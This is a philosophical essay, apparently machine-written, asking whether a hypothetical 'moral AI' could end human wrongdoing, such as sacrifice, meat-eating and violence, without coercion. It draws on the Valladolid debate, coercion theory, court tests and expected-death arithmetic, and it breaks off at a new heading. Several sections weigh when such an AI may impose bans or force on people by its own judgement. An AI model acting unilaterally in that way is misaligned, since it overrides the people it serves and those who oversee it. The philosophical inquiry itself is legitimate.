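# Non-coercive routes by which a capable moral AI could end human wrongdoing

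## The question and the terms it needs

A moral AI is a hypothetical AI system that correctly judges what is wrong, aims to stop it, and can act on a large scale. Such a system could stop much human wrongdoing by locking people up, disabling their weapons or threatening them. Whether it could end human wrongdoing without forcing anyone is a question in ethics and political philosophy.

Each part of that description sets aside a real problem. Assuming that the AI judges correctly sets aside the worry that it is mistaken, or that there is nothing for it to be right about. Assuming that it wants wrongs to stop sets aside the difficulty of giving an AI good goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the post *quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence* summarises, intelligence alone would not supply that wish, because a mind of any level of intelligence could pursue any goal.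 Assuming great ability sets aside most questions about the effort and resources needed. The report makes these large assumptions because if even a reformer with all these advantages needed force, weaker and less reliable reformers could hardly hope to do without it.

Even under these assumptions, people may still think the AI is wrong, and being right does not obviously entitle it to rule them.

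### The visitor and the sacrificed child

Suppose a visitor from a society far ahead in engineering and medicine arrives among farmers who kill a child every spring to bring the rain. The visitor rightly sees this as a terrible wrong and has weapons that could stop it by nightfall, but there are also five gentler routes. The visitor could dig irrigation channels, a substitute that would water the crops as the killing is supposed to. The visitor could pay the farmers for every spring that passes without a death. If most families take part only because all the others do, the visitor could help them drop the custom together. The visitor could also fill the granaries until nobody fears a dry year, which is the route of abundance and removes the need behind the wrong. Finally, the visitor could persuade the farmers, with honest reasons and evidence and without manipulation, that the rain does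 not depend on the child and that the killing is wrong. Most people would want the visitor to try some of these routes before using the weapons, an intuition close to the rule of the least restrictive means.

Sixteenth-century Spain debated a case much like this one. In April 1550 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted Spanish conquests in the Americas, and a panel of theologians and officials met at Valladolid to consider whether war was a just way to spread Christianity there. The humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas agreed on the goal but disagreed about the means (History Today, *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*). Sepúlveda held that Spanish rule would make Indigenous Americans upright and moral, and wrote that if they refused it, the Spanish might compel them "by force of arms" (quoted in Christian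 History Institute, *The Great Debate*).

Sepúlveda gave human sacrifice as one of his grounds for war. He estimated that the people of New Spain had sacrificed more than 20,000 victims a year, so that thirty years of Spanish rule had spared 600,000. Las Casas answered in written replies, translated in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023). He put the number below fifty a year, arguing that a country losing 20,000 people annually could not have been so populous, and said that twenty million people had died since the Spanish came. Both men were arguing a case, and neither's figures deserve much trust. Still, a war to rescue victims can kill more innocent people than the practice it ends, and that argument doesn't depend on exact figures.

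Las Casas also thought the war unnecessary, because preaching alone could end the sacrifices, though he did not expect it to work quickly. The wisest people in these societies endorsed the practice, so ordinary members had respectable grounds for their error and would not believe a Christian who corrected them, even after several attempts. And they would never have a duty to believe a preacher who arrived with plunderers and killers. This last point seems to me to hold without the theology, because a visitor who tries persuasion with an army at hand gives listeners a good reason to distrust what they hear.

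The dispute about what would work rested on a dispute about authority. Las Casas's *In Defense of the Indians* argues that even a people with no keenness of mind would have no duty to submit to those more intelligent, since natural law obliges people to do many things that nobody may force on them. A moral AI could accept this without giving up any of its judgements, because it might know exactly what people ought to do and still lack the right to make them do it.

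The Spanish case differs from the thought experiment in some ways. The conquerors wanted gold, whereas we assume a moral AI has no such motive. Las Casas also relied on doubts about whether sacrifice was wrong at all. Carman, a scholar of these debates, identifies three arguments in his work: that the wars were the worse evil, that sacrifice was an excusable error which almost every society had made, and that it did not violate natural law. The thought experiment's assumptions rule out the third. The other two still apply, because a practice can be seriously wrong even if the people who follow it are honestly mistaken and a war against them would do more harm.

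*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, presents a harder case. A human crew meets a less advanced species whose adults eat nearly all of their own children. The children can talk, and they protest as they die. The practice began as a way to keep the population within the food supply. Once the aliens had the technology, they could have altered themselves to have one child each, but they chose not to because by then they saw the winnowing itself as the central good of life. A substitute that serves the same practical purpose is no use to people who value the practice for its own sake. When one of the crew wonders about persuasion, the ship's psychologist replies that success might be worse than failure, because the aliens have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves if they came to believe they had done such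 a wrong.

The story shows that the gentler routes can all be available and still fail, though an invented species is no evidence about real ones. The roles are later reversed when the crew faces a species far stronger than humanity that intends to alter human beings at a fundamental level, as All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* describes. A reader commenting on a later chapter, *The Super Happy People*, asked how humans would want a stronger species with other values to deal with them. A moral AI would be in the position of the visitor in the thought experiment, with humans in the position of the farmers.

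### Threats, offers and baselines

Coercion means getting someone to act, or not to act, by force or by a threat to make them worse off. Most modern discussion of it starts from a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who concentrated on threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing something, P credibly tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive, and Q refrains at least partly for that reason. This account leaves out direct force. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) calls it the "pressure" approach and proposes a rival centred on the power to enforce one's decisions, by violence as well as by threats of it. A definition without force would miss the most obvious way a capable AI could coerce someone, which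 is to physically stop them, for example by barring a door.

An offer is a proposal that leaves the person no worse off than before if they refuse it. Offers and threats can take the same form, "I will do this if and only if you do that", and even use the same words. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but may be an offer when a company selling a life-saving drug does. To tell them apart, one has to compare the result of refusing with the situation the person would otherwise be in, which philosophers call the baseline.

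Suppose a café owner always pays a waiter two weeks late. This month she tells him that she will pay him on time if he works an extra Sunday for nothing. Compared with her usual practice, this is an offer, because he loses nothing by refusing, but compared with what she owes him, which is wages on the agreed day, it is a threat to withhold his money. Nozick gives a similar example with higher stakes, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he asks. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* calls the normally expected course of events the statistical baseline and the morally required course the moral baseline. Where the two differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten and the waiter would rather be paid on time, so both face threats.

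The choice of baseline matters especially when the target is a wrongdoer. Some philosophers hold that only illegitimate proposals coerce, so an employer who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" coerces nobody. Others reply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" plainly does coerce, however good the reason. If the first group were right, an AI whose judgements were always correct could threaten wrongdoers everywhere with fitting penalties and never coerce one of them. It would then be trivially true that the AI does not need coercion. The statistical baseline has a different fault, because it excuses the café owner and would also excuse an AI that took something from people, waited until they were used to the loss, and then sold it back to them.

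It is safer to apply both baselines, so that a proposal counts as an offer only if refusing it leaves the person no worse off than they would otherwise have been and no worse off than they were entitled to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the usual starting point for work on coercion, also thought that several baselines are useful, depending on what is at issue.

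The double test is strict enough that some harmless proposals count as threats. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer (*Coercion*, course handout, 2026). Similarly, an AI would fail the test if it gave a town free medicine for ten years and then made the supply conditional on the town giving up some practice, even if it had never owed anyone the medicine. With so powerful a supplier, it is probably better to err on the side of strictness, because people who have come to rely on a gift are easy to pressure with it.

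Some philosophers think that even a proposal that passes this test can coerce. Joel Feinberg described a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. In Feinberg's view he coerces her, even though he did not make the child ill, because refusal is unbearable. David Zimmerman set a stricter condition, that the proposer must be actively keeping the other person from something better. An example is an island's only employer who offers a pittance and stops the workers from building boats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion in such a case lies in stopping the boats, and that driving a hard bargain without interference of that kind is exploitation. That distinction seems clearer, though it makes the millionaire's conduct no less vile. To judge whether a moral AI is coercing people, one therefore has to look at what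 else it is doing to their alternatives as well as at what it offers. If it has the power to close those alternatives at will, that raises the separate complaint of domination, even if the AI never uses the power.

Social pressure is another borderline case. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that stigma could constrain people as tightly as law. Most later writers don't count mere disapproval as coercion. Under the definition above, a neighbour's disapproval is not coercion, but an organised threat to take away someone's livelihood is. A campaign to change a custom may involve both.

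### Three things "ending wrongdoing" can mean

Suppose the visitor succeeds and no child dies next spring. The act has stopped, but the farmers may still have their motive for it. Even if they have lost the motive, they may not have come to see the act as wrong.

Payment can achieve the first of these without the others. Farmers who are given grain to stop the sacrifices still fear drought and still believe that the gods want a child, so they may start again when the grain stops. Irrigation also removes the motive, because farmers with water in their fields no longer need to sacrifice for rain. But they may go on believing that their parents did right, and the motive will return if the channels silt up. Persuasion can change the belief without stopping the act. A father may be sure that the sacrifice is wrong and still hand over his daughter because he is afraid of the other families. Motives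 can also remain after the act and the belief have changed. A man who thinks violence is wrong and never hits anyone may still badly want to when somebody insults him.

Philosophers who wrote about law and force disagreed about how behaviour and conviction are connected. Immanuel Kant separated the motive of duty from the fear of punishment and thought the law needs fear for people whom duty does not move. Thomas Aquinas wrote that "force and fear" could make vicious people leave others in peace, and that through habit they might then become virtuous. Mill was less hopeful, at least about opinions. He wrote that social intolerance "roots out no opinions" and teaches people to disguise them. The disagreement also applies to gentler means. If Aquinas was right about habit, a payment or a substitute that merely stops the act might in time change the person too. But if behaviour can differ from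 conviction for generations, the AI would have to keep paying, or keep the substitute cheap, for as long as it wanted to prevent the act.

The first meaning matters most for the victim, since the child is alive whatever the farmers think. The other two matter mainly for predicting how long the change will last without the visitor, and for judging whether the farmers have become better people or only less dangerous ones.

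### Killing animals for food, and violence between people

Two kinds of conduct make useful test cases because they differ in almost every way that matters to the five routes. One is killing animals for food. People seriously dispute whether this is wrong. Some think an animal's interest in staying alive is enough to condemn it, while others think that killing is acceptable if the animal has lived well, or that animals lack the moral standing needed for killing them to be wrong. For this test case, we assume that the killing is wrong and that the AI knows it. Someone who rejects the assumption can still ask what would follow if it were true.

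The other case is violence between people, such as assault, murder and beatings at home. Almost everyone already agrees that most of this is wrong, and states already use force against it.

Most people who eat meat want the meal, not the animal's death, so an equally good substitute could remove the motive for killing animals without changing anyone's moral opinions. Some violence is similar, as when a robber wants only the wallet. But an attacker may want to hurt or humiliate the other person, and no product can substitute for that. Argument can offer a great deal to people who see nothing wrong with killing animals, if they will listen, but much less to a violent man who already agrees that violence is wrong and believes his own case is an exception.

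## Choosing the least restrictive way to stop a harm

The visitor's weapons could end the sacrifices by nightfall. Irrigation channels might take three years to dig, and a child would die each year. Under the rule of the least restrictive means, anyone with a justified aim must choose, from the options that would achieve it, the one that limits people's freedom least. People who accept this rule can still disagree about what the visitor should do, because it doesn't settle whether the channels "achieve" the aim if three children die before they are finished.

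Judges have faced the same problem when reviewing laws that limit rights, and philosophers have faced it when writing about self-defense. Their answers differ mainly in how much less effective a gentle option can be before one may use force instead.

### How courts compare a restriction with its alternatives

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test when a government restricts a right. The government must show that its aim is legitimate, that the restriction is suitable (it helps achieve the aim) and necessary (no gentler measure would achieve it), and that the benefits outweigh the damage. Canada's Supreme Court set out its version in *R v Oakes* in 1986. *Section 1*, Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Canadian Charter clause that allows reasonable limits on rights, describes how judges have applied the test since.

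Suppose the visitor had to defend a curfew before such a court. Armed guards would keep every farmer indoors on the days when the sacrifice usually takes place. Saving children is plainly an important enough aim, but the visitor must state it carefully, because the court will not accept an aim that merely describes the chosen means. Only a curfew could achieve the aim "to keep the farmers indoors". Similarly, the aim "no deaths from tonight onwards" would rule out every slow route.

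Suitability is easy to show, since one need only reasonably suppose that the measure may help. The curfew would fail this test only if, say, the farmers killed the child at home.

Necessity is a harder test. In *Oakes* the Court required a law to impair the right "as little as possible", but within months it was allowing legislatures a reasonable margin, according to Simon Fraser University's *The Oakes Test*. A government need not accept a less effective option, but the alternative doesn't have to match the restriction exactly. The restriction fails if something gentler would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". Channels might meet that standard if they saved every child from the second spring onwards, but surely not if they took thirty years to dig. The government carries the burden of proof, and the Court has traditionally refused to accept cost or convenience alone as justification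 for limiting a right.

Judges take full account of how badly the measure hurts people only at the last step. The curfew might be the gentlest effective measure and still be wrong if the guards had to shoot hundreds of farmers to enforce it. In practice, judges nearly always uphold a restriction that passes the comparison with gentler options. Department of Justice Canada counts one case in which a measure passed all the earlier steps and failed at the last.

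American courts apply a more demanding test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means to a compelling end, and it can defeat a proposed alternative by proving that the alternative would be less effective. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that threatened commercial websites with a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting sexual material harmful to children, with a defence for sites that checked visitors' ages. By five votes to four, the Court upheld an order blocking the law, because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would protect children less well. Filters were less restrictive because adults could switch them off. They also worked on foreign sites, which one witness thought carried 40% of the harmful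 material. A commission set up by Congress scored two kinds of filter at 6.5 and 7.4 for effectiveness, and two kinds of age check at 5.5 and 5.9.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the majority should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks. Filters were already on sale, and children were still seeing the material, some of them at the houses of friends whose parents had no filter. The law professor Eugene Volokh agreed with Breyer on this point in *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004). He thought that the law might still restrict speech too much to be justified, but that the Court should then have admitted it was giving up some protection for children, instead of reasoning as if filters alone would protect them just as well.

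The majority replied that if a restriction only had to add something to existing measures, the government could justify any restriction on speech. That is a good reason to require more than a small added benefit, and Breyer accepted that courts still had to weigh burdens and alternatives, but it doesn't make his comparison wrong. A moral AI could supply a substitute and impose a ban at the same time, so it should usually compare the gentle route alone with the gentle route plus force. Force will then nearly always seem to add something, unless it damages the gentle route. Las Casas thought force damaged preaching in this way, because nobody would believe a preacher who arrived with an army.

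In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court returned to age checks and upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. Six justices applied a looser test, under which a state need not choose the least restrictive means, partly because they considered the demanding test fatal to almost every law. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted to keep the demanding test but thought Texas might well pass it. She wrote that filters would be "irrelevant to the inquiry" if they were less effective than age checks. On her reading, a gentler option is excluded from the comparison if it is even slightly less effective.

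### A ladder of interventions

These tests require a way to tell which of two measures restricts people more. In its 2007 report *Public health*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed an "intervention ladder" for comparing policies by how intrusive they are. Hampshire County Council's *The Ladder of Intervention* describes the top rungs. The highest is eliminating choice, for example by compulsory isolation of the sick. The next is restricting choice, as when a government removes unhealthy foods from shops, followed by disincentives such as a tax on cigarettes. The lower rungs are incentives, changes to the default option, measures that make a choice easier, and information. On the bottom rung, the government does nothing or only monitors the situation.

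The five gentle routes belong on the lower half of this ladder. Payment is an incentive and persuasion is mostly information, while substitutes and abundance make it easier to choose something else. Helping people to drop a custom together combines information with practical help. Coercion, as defined earlier, begins at disincentives. A tax on meat leaves people who keep buying it worse off than they would be without the tax, so it counts as a mild threat. If the AI instead used its own resources to lower the substitute's price by the same amount, it would be making an offer.

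The ladder ranks policies by how intrusive they are, not by whether they work. If the early measures had no chance of working, many people could die while each was tried before moving up a rung. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics presented the ladder to help people think about whether a policy is justified, and also advised minimising measures that lack either individual consent or an adequate mandate.

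The council started from Mill's harm principle, that preventing harm to others is the only purpose for which society may compel someone against his will. It added that harm to others is usually necessary to justify coercion but may not be sufficient, because the drawbacks of intervening can outweigh the benefits. Killing and assault clearly harm others, so Mill's principle would not by itself forbid a moral AI from using force to stop them, but the AI would still have to show that the benefits of force outweighed its drawbacks.

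### Necessity in self-defence

Work on the ethics of self-defence gives the most careful treatment of how effective an alternative must be. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) starts from the ordinary view that defensive harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm. Someone who can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg.

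Lazar repairs this view in stages. The defender must count harm to bystanders as well as to the attacker, and give the bystanders' harm more weight because they have nothing to do with the attack. Whether his act is necessary also depends on the evidence available to him. In one of Lazar's examples, a man shoots his attacker dead although a button hidden under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. He had no way of knowing about the button, so for him the killing was necessary.

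The last repair concerns the chance of success. Suppose the defender can either disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, or shoot her dead. Disarming her has a 50% chance of saving his life, and shooting her has a 90% chance. Counting any option with some chance of success as an alternative would ignore his interests entirely, because he would have to try to disarm her even if that had only a 10% chance of saving him.

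If we instead counted only options with an equal or better chance, he could kill her to gain five percentage points when disarming her had an 85% chance. An attacker's life should count for less than her victim's, but surely not for that little. Counting options with "similar" chances as well would raise the same problem wherever we set the limit of what is similar.

Lazar concludes that no threshold works. The defender has to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the extra protection for the victims justifies the extra harm he risks inflicting. In one of Lazar's examples, the first option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, and the second inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second option is more effective, but some of its harm is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units to avert four more.

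*Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka, 2014) similarly treats necessity as proportionality applied to a comparison. One judges whether a war is proportionate by subtracting its harms from its benefits, and whether it is a last resort by doing the same for the alternatives and comparing the results. The comparison would be easy if some alternative achieved all the same goods, but often none does, and some alternatives carry risks of their own.

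The rule of the least restrictive means therefore has two versions:

- On the strict version, coercion is wrong only if a gentler option would work equally well.
- On the trade-off version, coercion can also be wrong when the gentler option would work somewhat less well, because the extra protection for victims is too small to justify the extra force.

The strict version counts fewer options as alternatives, so it permits more force. Kagan's reading of the American test is close to the strict version. The Canadian standard leans towards the trade-off version, since a law can fail even if the alternative doesn't match it exactly. Lazar's 85% case seems a good reason to prefer the trade-off version, though with many victims the two versions differ less than one might expect.

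### A slow substitute against a fast ban

Suppose a practice kills one million victims a year, and a substitute would end it in a straight-line decline over 20 years. The yearly toll would average half a million, so 10 million victims would die before the practice ended.

If a ban works, the practice ends after one year, during which one million victims die. But people may defy the ban, elect leaders who repeal it, and reject the substitute because they associate it with the ban. If this backlash keeps the practice at its full rate for 20 more years, 20 million victims die. The 20-year decline then begins, during which another 10 million die, for a total of 30 million.

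If the ban has a 40% chance of success, the expected number of deaths is 0.4 × 1 million plus 0.6 × 30 million, or 18.4 million, compared with 10 million deaths with the substitute. The ban would then be both more coercive and worse for the victims, so it fails under either version of the rule.

If the ban's chance of success is *p*, its expected toll in millions is *p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 29*p*. The two tolls are equal when 30 − 29*p* = 10, which gives *p* = 20/29, about 69%. The ban saves lives on average only if its chance of success is higher than that.

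Above this point, the two versions of the rule can give different answers. At 70%, the ban's expected toll is 9.7 million, which is 300,000 fewer deaths than with the substitute. The strict version no longer rules out the ban, because the substitute is less effective. The trade-off version still requires that saving 300,000 expected lives justify forcing a whole society to change. Saving that many lives almost certainly justifies fining sellers, but if the force used is a war, the people killed in it must also be counted, and they may outnumber the victims it saves.

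Suppose someone thinks that sparing a society the ban is worth one million deaths. The ban must then bring the expected toll down to nine million, which requires a 72% chance of success. If they think it is worth three million deaths, the ban needs a 79% chance. Even these enormous values raise the required chance by only three and ten percentage points. A ban that was certain to work would save nine million victims, and few people would let nine million die to avoid an ordinary law. When the toll is large, then, most of the argument against force must rest on the chance that it will fail.

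The assumptions about failure therefore matter a great deal. The figures are invented, and real substitutes may spread more slowly or stall. In general, if the substitute takes *T* years and the backlash lasts *D* years, the ban needs a chance of success of at least *D* / (*D* + *T*/2 − 1). The table gives some results.

| Time the substitute takes | Backlash of 5 years | Backlash of 10 years | Backlash of 20 years |
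|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 56% | 71% | 83% |
| 20 years | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| 40 years | 21% | 34% | 51% |

If the substitute is slow and the backlash is short, a ban is worth trying for the victims' sake even if it will probably fail. If a failed ban did not delay the substitute, *D* would be zero, and trying the ban would not hurt the victims. As in Breyer's comparison, adding a ban to a substitute helps the victims unless the ban's failure delays the substitute. Someone who opposes the ban on the victims' behalf therefore needs evidence of a lasting backlash, not just evidence that the ban would be unpopular.

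A later ban is safer but saves fewer victims. After ten years of decline, the practice has halved and 7.5 million victims have died. Another 2.5 million will die if the decline simply continues. If a ban succeeded at that stage, half a million victims would still die in its first year, so it would save two million. It would probably also meet less resistance, since many people would already have changed.

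This comparison weighs expected deaths the same as certain ones. At an 80% chance of success, the ban's expected toll is 6.8 million, well below the substitute's, but the ban still carries a 20% chance of 30 million deaths. A cautious reformer might reasonably want a higher chance of success than the minimum in the table.

### The victims of delay

The 10 million victims who die while the substitute spreads have not agreed to wait. It seems unfair that they should die to preserve their killers' freedom, and the same objection applies to Las Casas's patience with the people who practised human sacrifice.

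Below the 69% mark, more victims would die under the ban than under the substitute, and those victims would not have consented either. A guardian who cared only about the victims, and did not know which of them would live, would therefore choose the substitute. At 40%, refusing to use force would save an expected 8.4 million lives.

The complaint is much stronger above the mark. If the ban has an 80% chance of success, choosing the substitute means 3.2 million more expected deaths. On Lazar's account, a defender who is reluctant to hurt his attacker may choose a gentler option that is less likely to work, provided it inflicts no unjustified harm. But that defender is risking his own life, while a moral AI that did the same would be risking other people's, and its reluctance to coerce is a poor reason to do that.

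A better reason would be the harm a ban does to people who have never taken part in the practice. Enforcement may involve searches, surveillance and mistaken arrests, and Lazar's argument about bystanders applies to everyone who suffers these, so their interests count in full. Lazar suggests that if an attacker will use a bystander as a human shield, the defender should perhaps accept some extra risk to avoid shooting. Similarly, the victims of a practice might have to bear some extra risk to spare innocent people a violent campaign against it. It would be hard to argue that victims should bear millions of deaths to spare innocent people a mild ban.

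How much the delay matters also depends on who the victims are. Someone who gives a chicken's life a thousandth of the weight of a human life would treat the loss of nine million chickens as equivalent to the loss of nine thousand people, which is still a large loss to accept for the freedom to buy chicken.

While the practice declines, the AI could also shelter children who run away from the sacrifice, and it could use all five gentle routes at once. If this shortened the decline from 20 years to 10, the toll would fall from 10 million to five million without any ban. A fair comparison sets a ban against the best combination of gentle measures, which may work much faster than any one of them.

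### Measuring restrictiveness

Deaths are easy to count, but there is no agreed unit for lost freedom. A small fine for ten million people and ten years in prison for a hundred people restrict freedom in different ways, with no obvious way to compare the totals. It is also unclear whether constant surveillance with mild penalties is worse than harsh penalties with almost no surveillance.

In the American cases, experienced judges disagreed widely about the burden of age checks. In the 2004 case, Breyer called it modest, noting that a site could store an identification number for 15 to 20 cents and that a user could get verified for less than $20 a year. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the same law threatened lawful speakers with prison. In 2025, the majority treated the burden of proving one's age as incidental, while Kagan described people handing over information about their viewing habits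 to a website that might sell it or lose it to hackers.

Even the order of the ladder is open to dispute. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Nuffield version rests on the assumption that people have the most autonomy when nobody intervenes. It proposes a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can increase autonomy as well as reduce it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics itself accepted that compulsory schooling infringes freedom but also gives children the abilities they need to run their own lives. Likewise, a ban on sacrifice might free the father who hands over his daughter only because he fears the other families.

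These are good reasons to doubt any precise score, but the AI can still apply the rule in some cases without one. Digging channels restricts the farmers less than shooting at them on any sensible measure, and a warning restricts them less than a warning followed by prison. For harder pairs, the AI could ask the people concerned which measure they would rather live under. Canadian courts give some weight to this sort of evidence, since a government can cite its consultation with the people affected to show that it explored a range of options. But those people may disagree, and wrongdoers have an interest in calling every effective measure intolerable.

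Some uncertainty will remain even if the AI judges correctly, because there may be no fact about whether surveillance or prison restricts people more. The legal practice of putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom seems sensible here. When two measures protect victims about equally and nobody can say which is less restrictive, neither is clearly forbidden. But if only one uses force, whoever proposes it should have to show what the force adds.

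The scale leaves out the victim's loss of freedom because that loss already counts as the harm the measure is meant to prevent. The sacrificed child does lose far more freedom than any farmer under a curfew, but treating that loss as a restriction too would count it twice.

### What greater ability changes

Even a very capable AI might sometimes need force, because a gentler way might not always exist. Breyer warned human courts against assuming that one does. He argued that filters might protect children perfectly given unlimited money and better science, but that the law cannot require a government to disprove the existence of "magic solutions". Justice Harry Blackmun had made a similar point in 1979, writing that only an unimaginative judge would fail to think of something a little less restrictive.

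This excuse would be weaker for a moral AI, which might be able to engineer some solutions that would be magic for Congress. The man was justified because he could not have known about the button hidden under his desk, but an AI that had searched the room would know. Lazar notes that in almost every case where a defender kills an attacker, a shot at the right place and angle would have disabled the attacker instead. Human defenders can justify killing because they don't know which shot that is. An AI that did know could not justify it that way, so the necessity test becomes stricter as the defender's knowledge grows.

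Unfortunately, a more capable AI can also use force more reliably. It might design a ban that few people could evade and predict which version would provoke the least resistance. If that raised the chance of success from 40% to 95%, the ban's expected toll would fall from 18.4 million to 2.45 million. The case for the ban over a 20-year substitute would then be very strong.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on how fast the AI can make the substitute. In the example, even a perfect ban takes a year and results in a million deaths, so the most lives it can save is the substitute's death toll minus one million. That is nine million lives with a 20-year substitute, 1.5 million with a five-year one, and none with a two-year one. In the five-year case, if the backlash would last 20 years, the ban needs a 93% chance of success to save any lives on average. An AI that improves both options therefore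 shrinks the possible benefit of force, as long as it can speed up the substitute.

Making a ban nearly certain to succeed may also make it more restrictive. Bans fail largely because people resist them, and one way to prevent failure is to watch people more closely and leave them fewer ways to resist. A ban with a 95% chance of success might then be much harsher than one with a 40% chance, and the two should not have the same place on the ladder. This argument does not apply if an AI makes the ban succeed through better design alone, without more surveillance or punishment.

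There may be no fast, gentle way to stop some conduct. No substitute will satisfy a man who beats his wife because he wants to hurt her, however capable the AI becomes. Offering her a safe home is gentle, and may be enough if she can leave and he does not follow her. If he follows her and nothing gentler will protect her in time, both versions of the rule allow the AI to stop him.

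## When a new technology has replaced a harmful practice, and when it has not

The comparison between a slow substitute and a fast ban was based on the assumption that the substitute would eventually work. Some substitutes have worked, but others went almost unused for decades, and some new technologies made a harmful practice far more common.

### How a substitute changes what people do

A substitute is a product or method that serves the purpose of a harmful practice without the harm. Its most obvious effect is to reduce what people expect to lose by stopping. For example, farmers who believe their harvest will fail without a sacrifice would have less to fear from stopping if they had irrigation channels.

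A substitute also removes the excuse that a harmful practice is necessary. In 1819 the House of Lords debated a bill to stop chimney sweeps from sending small boys up chimneys. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the Earl of Lauderdale said he would be happy to see the practice abolished, but that no machine could yet take the boys' place. He offered to drop his opposition if machines could sweep nearly all of London's chimneys. Once a good enough machine exists, someone who argues like this has to give way or find another argument.

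Finally, a substitute can weaken the people who profit from the practice. Their customers leave, and the firms that sell the substitute want the old trade to end. But people in the old trade often expect this, and may attack the substitute while it is still new.

*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) identifies five ways in which technology has changed morality. The simplest is by giving people new options, as the contraceptive pill did when it let women have sex with little risk of pregnancy. Technology also changes what people gain or lose by a choice, including honour and the welfare of animals as well as money. Some people already think a practice is wrong but feel they would lose too much by stopping, and an alternative that reduces that loss lets them act on their belief. Others have never asked whether the practice is wrong because they see no alternative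 to it. In both cases a good substitute can bring rapid change, particularly if campaigners are ready to point it out.

Technology can also unsettle an old norm, as pistols did when they opened duelling to men outside the aristocracy. Both sides of a moral dispute can use it. For example, activists film cruelty on factory farms, and the farms use cameras to keep activists out.

The fifth way is slower and works through a "moral niche", a set of surroundings in which some norms survive more easily than others. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after children, so in societies that farmed with ploughs, men tended to work in the fields while women worked at home. Societies that farmed with hoes and digging sticks divided the work more evenly. Women in societies with a history of ploughing are still less likely to have jobs, own firms or sit in parliament,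 after allowing for income, religion and many other differences. The effect is small, but it has outlasted the farming that caused it. A moral AI that introduced a substitute for a harmful practice would therefore need to consider what customs might grow up around the substitute.

Reformers can also set out to create a substitute. The American campaigner Margaret Sanger founded a birth control league in 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation helped pay for the research that produced the contraceptive pill. Worldwide, the number of people using contraception rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. Hopster and colleagues attribute the change in sexual morality over those years only partly to the pill, since women were also entering the workforce and people were becoming more individualistic.

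### The displacement ratio

A substitute can sell well without replacing the harmful practice. The displacement ratio is the number of units of the old practice avoided for each unit of the substitute used. Suppose a town eats 1,000 meat meals a week. A shop starts selling a plant-based version, and the town then eats 200 of those and 950 meat meals a week. The 200 new meals replaced 50 meat meals, so the ratio is 50/200, or 0.25. The other 150 were extra food or replaced other foods, such as beans.

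This calculation assumes that the town would otherwise have kept eating 1,000 meat meals. If the town was growing and would have eaten 1,050, the new product prevented 100 meat meals, and the ratio is 0.5. Nobody can observe what the town would have done without the shop, so the ratio is always an estimate. The ratio can be negative if the new product makes the old practice cheaper or more useful.

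At a constant ratio of 0.25, the town would have to eat 4,000 plant-based meals a week to give up its 1,000 meat meals, which is unrealistic. If the ratio stays that low, selling more of the substitute will never end the practice. Either the substitute has to improve until people choose it in place of meat, or something else has to lead them to stop eating meat.

The American sociologist Richard York has found low displacement ratios in several industries. His *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012) compares most of the world's countries over fifty years. On average, each unit of non-fossil energy displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy. For electricity alone, the figure was less than a tenth. In *Troublesome Trends in Meat Consumption*, York later described a similar result for food between 1961 and 2013. World poultry consumption per person rose fivefold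 and fish and shellfish consumption doubled, but neither rise noticeably reduced the consumption of other meat.

York calls this the "displacement paradox". He thinks the main cause is that modern economies, especially capitalist ones, are driven to grow, so producers sell the new product as well as the old one. Large companies also use their political influence to protect the old product. He concludes that societies have to suppress the most harmful products directly, and told the BBC's *Fossil fuels* that a carbon tax was one way to do it.

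These results are a good reason not to assume a ratio of one, but they don't show that substitutes in general will fail. York compared countries over time rather than running an experiment, so if some unmeasured change, such as a growing taste for meat, raised consumption of both chicken and beef, the estimates would understate displacement. The energy study also covers a period before solar and wind power became cheap. And the companies that sold more chicken were not trying to end the sale of beef. (Replacing beef with chicken would also kill more animals, because it takes a hundred or more chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.) A substitute that reformers design to beat the old product on taste and price might do much better.

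### Whale oil and petroleum

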